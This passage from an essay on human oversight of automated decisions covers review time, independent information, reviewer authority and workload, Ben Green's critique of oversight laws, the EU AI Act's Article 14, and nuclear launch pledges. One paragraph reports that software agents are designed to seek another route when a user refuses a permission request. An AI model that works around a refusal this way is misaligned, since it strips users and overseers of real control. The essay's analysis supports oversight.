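A person can stop a wrong action only if they have time to examine it, have information that could reveal the mistake, are able to refuse, and are still paying attention. If any of these conditions is missing, h, the share of wrong actions stopped, is zero. If each holds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, h is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Among 1,000 proposals, ten of them wrong, the person would then stop about four wrong ones. If f, the share of right actions stopped, is 1 per cent, they would also stop about ten right ones. Even if delay did no harm, a wrong firing would have to be about 2.4 times as bad as a failure to fire to justify the check.

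Operators need enough time to learn something new before they act. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work if they had several minutes to find out what was happening. For failures that needed a response within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic one. If engineers could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

A person checking an automatic trigger needs information from a source other than the trigger. Extra reviewers, like extra sensors, help only if they draw on different sources. The NORAD officers could contact the radar stations directly, whereas the Minab reviewers apparently shared one outdated record.

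Authority means that a refusal stops the action and does not ruin the person who refuses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses one. A user may therefore refuse a step without preventing the result. The study suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse, which would also help users save their attention for the cases that need it.

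The number of reviewers has to suit the number of cases. If a target takes ten minutes to examine properly and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, that reviewer can handle 36 a day, and 1,000 targets would take 28 reviewers a full day. Reviewers with too few cases get out of practice because they almost never see a wrong one. Organisations can compensate with realistic exercises that include staged mistakes, though these can only rehearse mistakes that somebody has thought of.

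### What the rules require

Lawmakers often require human oversight without asking whether it will work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some ban decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

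Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This is a much better test than checking only that a person is present. However, it would be expensive for small agencies, and an experiment built from foreseen cases provides little evidence of how officials would handle an unforeseen one.

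The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling made it harder for companies to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each decision.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. Another article will require organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

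These provisions cover authority well and information fairly well, though a person who can interpret a system's output may still lack an independent source to check it against. They set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases per person. The Act also does not apply to military systems, so it would not cover a targeting platform like Maven.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, it requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested similar measures in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Teaching people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss what the computer failed to report. Pairs made as many mistakes as individuals, but they worked together, so the separate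 checks that the Act requires might work better.

States have made simpler promises about nuclear weapons. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

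The pledges rule out a fully automatic deterrent, and a leader would face very few launch decisions, but the pledges do not guarantee enough time to make them. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less. After the military had detected and assessed an attack, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. The American pledge covers the information that reaches the president, but a person who passes on a computer's warning adds nothing unless they can check it against another source. The officers who would carry out a launch order are trained to confirm that it is authentic, and have little opportunity to ask whether the attack is real.

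Governments could give their leaders more time by deciding not to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. Missile submarines that can survive a first strike make this possible, and Yarynich thought Perimeter served the same purpose. None of the pledges requires governments to wait this long.
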